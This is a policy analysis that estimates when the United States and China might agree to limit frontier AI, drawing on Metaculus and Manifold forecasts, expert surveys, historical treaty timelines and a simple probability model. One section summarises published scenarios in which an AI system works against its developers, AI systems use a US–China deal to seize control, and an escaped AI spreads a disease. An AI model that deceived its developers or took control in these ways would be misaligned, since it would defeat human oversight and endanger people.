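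Export controls are harder to justify as a measure with few drawbacks. They keep chip production concentrated but aggravate the dispute over chips, which would complicate any talks on training limits. Location checks have a similar problem. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips after American legislators had proposed tracking exported chips. A check that Chinese and American engineers could examine, and that sent its results to both governments, would take longer to develop but would be more useful to a later treaty.

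## Forecasts of when an agreement could arrive

The date of an agreement matters because a cap on training signed in 2035 would probably be much harder to enforce than one signed in 2028. Few people have published forecasts of that date. Most of the forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines the estimates of volunteer forecasters, and Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that any user can write.

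### What the questions count

Three forecasting questions come fairly close to covering a substantive agreement, in which the United States and China accept real limits or inspections. One appears in a list on Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026* page, but its title doesn't specify whether a political commitment would be enough. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* includes a question about an agreement that must restrict frontier research and give extinction risk as the reason. Under the original rules, an agreement between any two of eight major powers, such as Britain and France, would have counted.

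Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has the strictest rules, which require enforcement through measures such as chip controls, inspections or penalties. But a moratorium without China could count if an American-led coalition adopted it and threatened countries that refused to join.

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* includes two looser questions. They cover treaties that control or monitor AI development, so a duty to report large training runs might be enough. In October 2025 forecasters gave a 26 per cent chance that both countries would sign such a treaty before 2030 and a 16 per cent chance that both would be party to one. These figures imply roughly a six in ten chance that, if both countries signed, the treaty would also bind them by then. By June 2026 the figure for signing had fallen to 12 per cent on what appears to be the same question,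 shown on Metaculus' *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment* page.

Other questions are about new organisations. Any three G7 countries could satisfy Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) is about an agency to oversee "transformative" AI. The rules of Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* explicitly allow the United States and China to stay out. A single country could settle Manifold's *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* by ratifying the draft treaty, even if it never entered into force.

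| Question | Source and date | Forecasters | Chance | Weakest result that might count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | Metaculus, June 2026 | 144 | 9% | A political commitment |
| Agreement "restricting frontier AI research to mitigate extinction risks", signed by at least the US and China before 2027 | Manifold, May 2026 | 11 | 8% | Limits without verification |
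| "Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by EOY 2033?" | Manifold, March 2026 | 9 | 23% | A US-led moratorium without China |
| "AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development", signed by the US and China | Metaculus, June 2026 | 31 | 12% before 2030, 36% before 2035, 45% before 2040 | An unratified duty to report |
| The same kind of treaty, with the US and China as parties | Metaculus, October 2025 | 22 | 16% before 2030, 25% before 2035 | A ratified duty to report |
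| "New international organization focused on AI safety", with three G7 countries, before 2029 | Metaculus, July 2026 | 86 | 35% | An advisory body without the US or China |
| "International AI regulatory agency, like IAEA", before 2030 | Metaculus, December 2024 | 69 | 50% | An agency without China |
| "Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force by May 30, 2027?" | Manifold, December 2025 | 20 | 64% | A treaty body without the US or China |

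Only the first row both covers something close to a substantive agreement and draws on estimates from more than a few dozen people. None of the questions requires both countries to accept inspections. The US–China figures all predate the attack on Hugging Face and the September summit, so current estimates could be quite different.

The June figures give a 24 per cent chance that a treaty will be signed in 2030–34, twice the chance for the years before. By then, better training methods may have made today's proposed caps useless. But forecasters may not be imagining a cap. The first Metaculus page also gave a 39.9 per cent chance of American restrictions on computing capacity before 2050, lower than the 45 per cent chance of a signed treaty before 2040, although different people answered the two questions.

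Manifold's numbers need particular care. In *AI Doom Markets*, a post that introduced the moratorium market and several others, Kendiukhov warns that many of these markets have little trading. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed a 25 per cent chance that the two governments would adopt a common safety test by the end of 2027, but nobody had placed a bet. The automated system that wrote the question put the chance at 7 per cent.

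Expert surveys offer less information on timing. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses to a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, between April and June 2026. The median forecast for 2035 was 29 on a scale of 0 to 100, where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. More than 70 per cent of respondents thought a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent. A plurality thought a US–China deal was the most likely catalyst for a wider binding agreement, but the survey gave no date or probability for one.

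### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have been right that no treaty would come quickly. On Metaculus' *US TikTok ban or forced sale* page, 11 people gave a US–China AI treaty a 1 per cent chance if the TikTok measure went ahead. It did, and no treaty followed. The prediction was easy, and a forecast of 5 per cent would have scored almost as well, so the result is little evidence of who can forecast 2030.

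The longer-term forecasts have fallen, partly because less time remains. In January 2025, 19 people forecasting on the Metaculus question *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* put the chance that one would be signed before 2030 at 35 per cent. With the same chance per year, the figure would have fallen to about 27 per cent by June 2026. It fell to 12 per cent, so forecasters had also become more pessimistic.

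Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) put the chance of a new safety organisation at 46 per cent in September 2025. The forecast had fallen to 35 per cent by July 2026, when the passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 37 per cent. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 20 per cent chance for 2030 in October 2024. That forecast fell to 16 per cent a year later, about as much as expected from the passage of time.

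The forecasts from an earlier workshop have also been fairly accurate. Metaculus and FLI's *AI risk and policy forecasts* drew on about 20 participants, with five or six answering each question. They thought that before 2027 the US was unlikely to take policy action that really reduced existential risk, unless an AI incident raised the odds. The incidents came in 2026, but the federal response consisted mostly of voluntary measures.

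The September summit was a harder test of forecasts because analysts made specific predictions just before it. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* quoted Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who expected little beyond a statement of principles and thought a joint working group unlikely. He said that going further "might also need some accident or crisis". In Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but Sam Altman thought a deal need not be hard and could fit in a "one-page document".

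The summit produced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue, which was somewhat more than Jiang expected, but no binding text. The sceptics were right that the outcome would be limited, though they were slightly too pessimistic about talks.

### What scenario authors assume

Scenarios describe how a deal might come about, but not how likely it is. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 while the United States and China race towards superintelligence. That October, a leak reveals that the leading American system may be working against its developers.

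The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the Americans slow down and build a safer system, and in the second they carry on. Both include a US–China deal, in 2028 and 2029 respectively, but the leak does not directly cause either. The governments bargain after superintelligent systems have transformed the military competition, and the systems do much of the negotiating. In the second ending, the American and Chinese systems use the deal to take control.

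A deal at that stage would be too late to prevent dangerous systems from being built. It would also rely on AI to solve verification, so each government would have to trust a system it might not be able to check.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares published five months later, contains a bleaker story. An escaped AI spreads a disease that causes cancer, and people give AI more computing power to search for cures. Neither scenario has a disaster that leads promptly to negotiations, which is the route Chatham House wants governments to prepare for.

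### A base rate from earlier technologies

As a rough check on these forecasts, the table shows how long leading powers took to accept a first binding international limit on each of five technologies.

| Technology | Starting point | First binding limit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | First test, 1945 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 |
| Intercontinental missiles | First successful test, 1957 | SALT interim agreement, 1972 | 15 |
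| Spaceflight | Sputnik, 1957 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 10 |
| Weather modification | First cloud-seeding flight, 1946 | Ban on hostile use, 1977 | 31 |
| CFCs | First commercial production, about 1930 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 57 |

The median is 18 years. That would put a first limit on AI in 2040 if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, or in 2030 if counted from 2012, when an image-recognition system called AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom.

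A yearly rate is more useful. The five technologies went a total of about 130 years before their first limits, or one limit every 26 years. At that rate, the chance of a first limit within five years is about 18 per cent. But the table leaves out technologies that governments never limited. Adding 38 years of self-spreading malware and 25 years of armed drones lowers the five-year chance to about 12 per cent. These figures count any first limit, including treaties that barely slowed development.

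The timing of an agreement also depends on how long it takes to reach one after a shock. Bristol AI Safety Centre's *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment* examines whether governments could recognise the danger early enough for an agreement to reduce it. The binding agreements that followed the *Titanic*, the Cuban Missile Crisis, the *Torrey Canyon*, the ozone hole, Chernobyl (two agreements) and SARS took a median of 26 months to sign or adopt. At that pace, a shock after October 2027 would come too late for an agreement before 2030.

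An AI agreement could come faster than agreements on missiles did, because two governments could agree on the first text without waiting for the rest of the world, and an escaped AI system could harm both within hours. It could also take longer, because AI has far more commercial users than missiles did and satellites cannot show what a chip is computing. It is easier for countries to agree quickly when they give up nothing they are using. For example, the Council of Europe opened a ban on human cloning for signature in January 1998, eleven months after scientists announced Dolly the sheep, but neither the United States nor China joined.

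### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how these uncertainties combine. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year of a serious AI incident, bad enough to dominate the news in both countries. All the inputs are illustrative. The chance of at least one such incident in five years is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If an agreement follows an incident 10 to 25 per cent of the time, the chance of reaching one this way is about 7 to 17 per cent over five years. A 1 per cent chance each year of a deal without an incident, perhaps as part of a trade bargain, would add up to about 5 per cent over the same period. If the two routes are independent, the combined chance is about 11 to 21 per cent.

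If the chance that an agreement follows an incident is 15 per cent, the total is 14.5 per cent. The next table shows which input matters most by halving and doubling each one from this baseline while leaving the others unchanged.

| Input | Starting value | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a serious incident | 20% | 10.7% | 18.1% |
| Chance that an agreement follows | 15% | 9.7% | 24.1% |
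| Yearly chance of a deal without an incident | 1% | 12.3% | 18.7% |

In the model, the overall probability of an agreement depends most on the chance that one follows an incident. More frequent incidents add less and less, because at least one is already likely. Better preparation could therefore raise the overall probability more than additional incidents would. The model treats several incidents as a single opportunity, which may be too pessimistic if repeated incidents weaken resistance to an agreement.

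There is little direct evidence for this input. In the October 2025 Metaculus collection, 34 forecasters gave a 78 per cent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. The implied 22 per cent chance of an adequate response is near the top of the range used here, but "insufficient" is a matter of judgement and an adequate response might not include a treaty.

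The model also leaves out the delay between an incident and a signature. If that delay is 26 months, only incidents in the first 34 months can produce an agreement in time, and the probability of an agreement by this route falls to about 5 to 12 per cent. The kind of agreement matters even more. A 10 to 25 per cent chance that a serious incident leads to an agreement seems plausible for a duty to notify but high for a cap on training. If only 2 per cent of serious incidents led to a cap, the probability of reaching one by this route would be little more than 1 per cent.

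Metaculus's forecast of a 9 per cent chance before 2029 equals about 17 per cent over five years if the yearly chance stays constant. That is close to the historical rate and within the model's range. The match is weak support for these estimates, because the model's inputs are invented and the historical rate includes much weaker limits.

### Signs that should change the estimate

Each sign below should change at least one of the model's inputs.

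| Sign | Effect on the estimate | Input it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments put limits on AI development on the dialogue's agenda | Raises it | A deal without an incident |
| Each names one agency to lead the talks, with technical staff | Raises it | An agreement after an incident |
| Both publish the same definition of a reportable incident | Raises it | An agreement after an incident |
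| Republican senators endorse a specific text | Raises it | Both routes |
| An AI accident does serious harm in both countries | Raises it sharply | The chance of an incident becomes 100% |
| Washington penalises Chinese laboratories for distillation and Beijing retaliates | Lowers it | A deal without an incident |
| Either government suspends the incident channel | Lowers it | Both routes |

The agenda is an early sign of whether the talks could lead to limits, because American experts disagree about their purpose. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Chris McGuire wants agreements that would put some constraints on China and modest ones on the United States. Brookings objects to treating the dialogue like an arms control negotiation. If the two governments share Brookings' view, even a successful dialogue may never lead to limits.

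Staffing is easier to observe. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for diplomacy on its risks. China has a similar problem. American officials had wanted a working group with technical expertise and authority to negotiate before the September summit, so creating one would be concrete progress.

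Senators' statements are weak evidence unless they are specific. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor in May that he supported dialogue about parameters "just so there is some kind of international agreement". That is more encouraging than opposition, but it does not commit him to supporting a treaty with inspections.

A serious incident that led to no agreement should only slightly lower the estimated chance that the next one leads to an agreement. If an analyst thinks it equally likely that agreements follow 10 per cent or 25 per cent of such incidents, the average estimate is 17.5 per cent. After one incident without an agreement, it falls to 16.8 per cent. After four, it falls to about 15 per cent.
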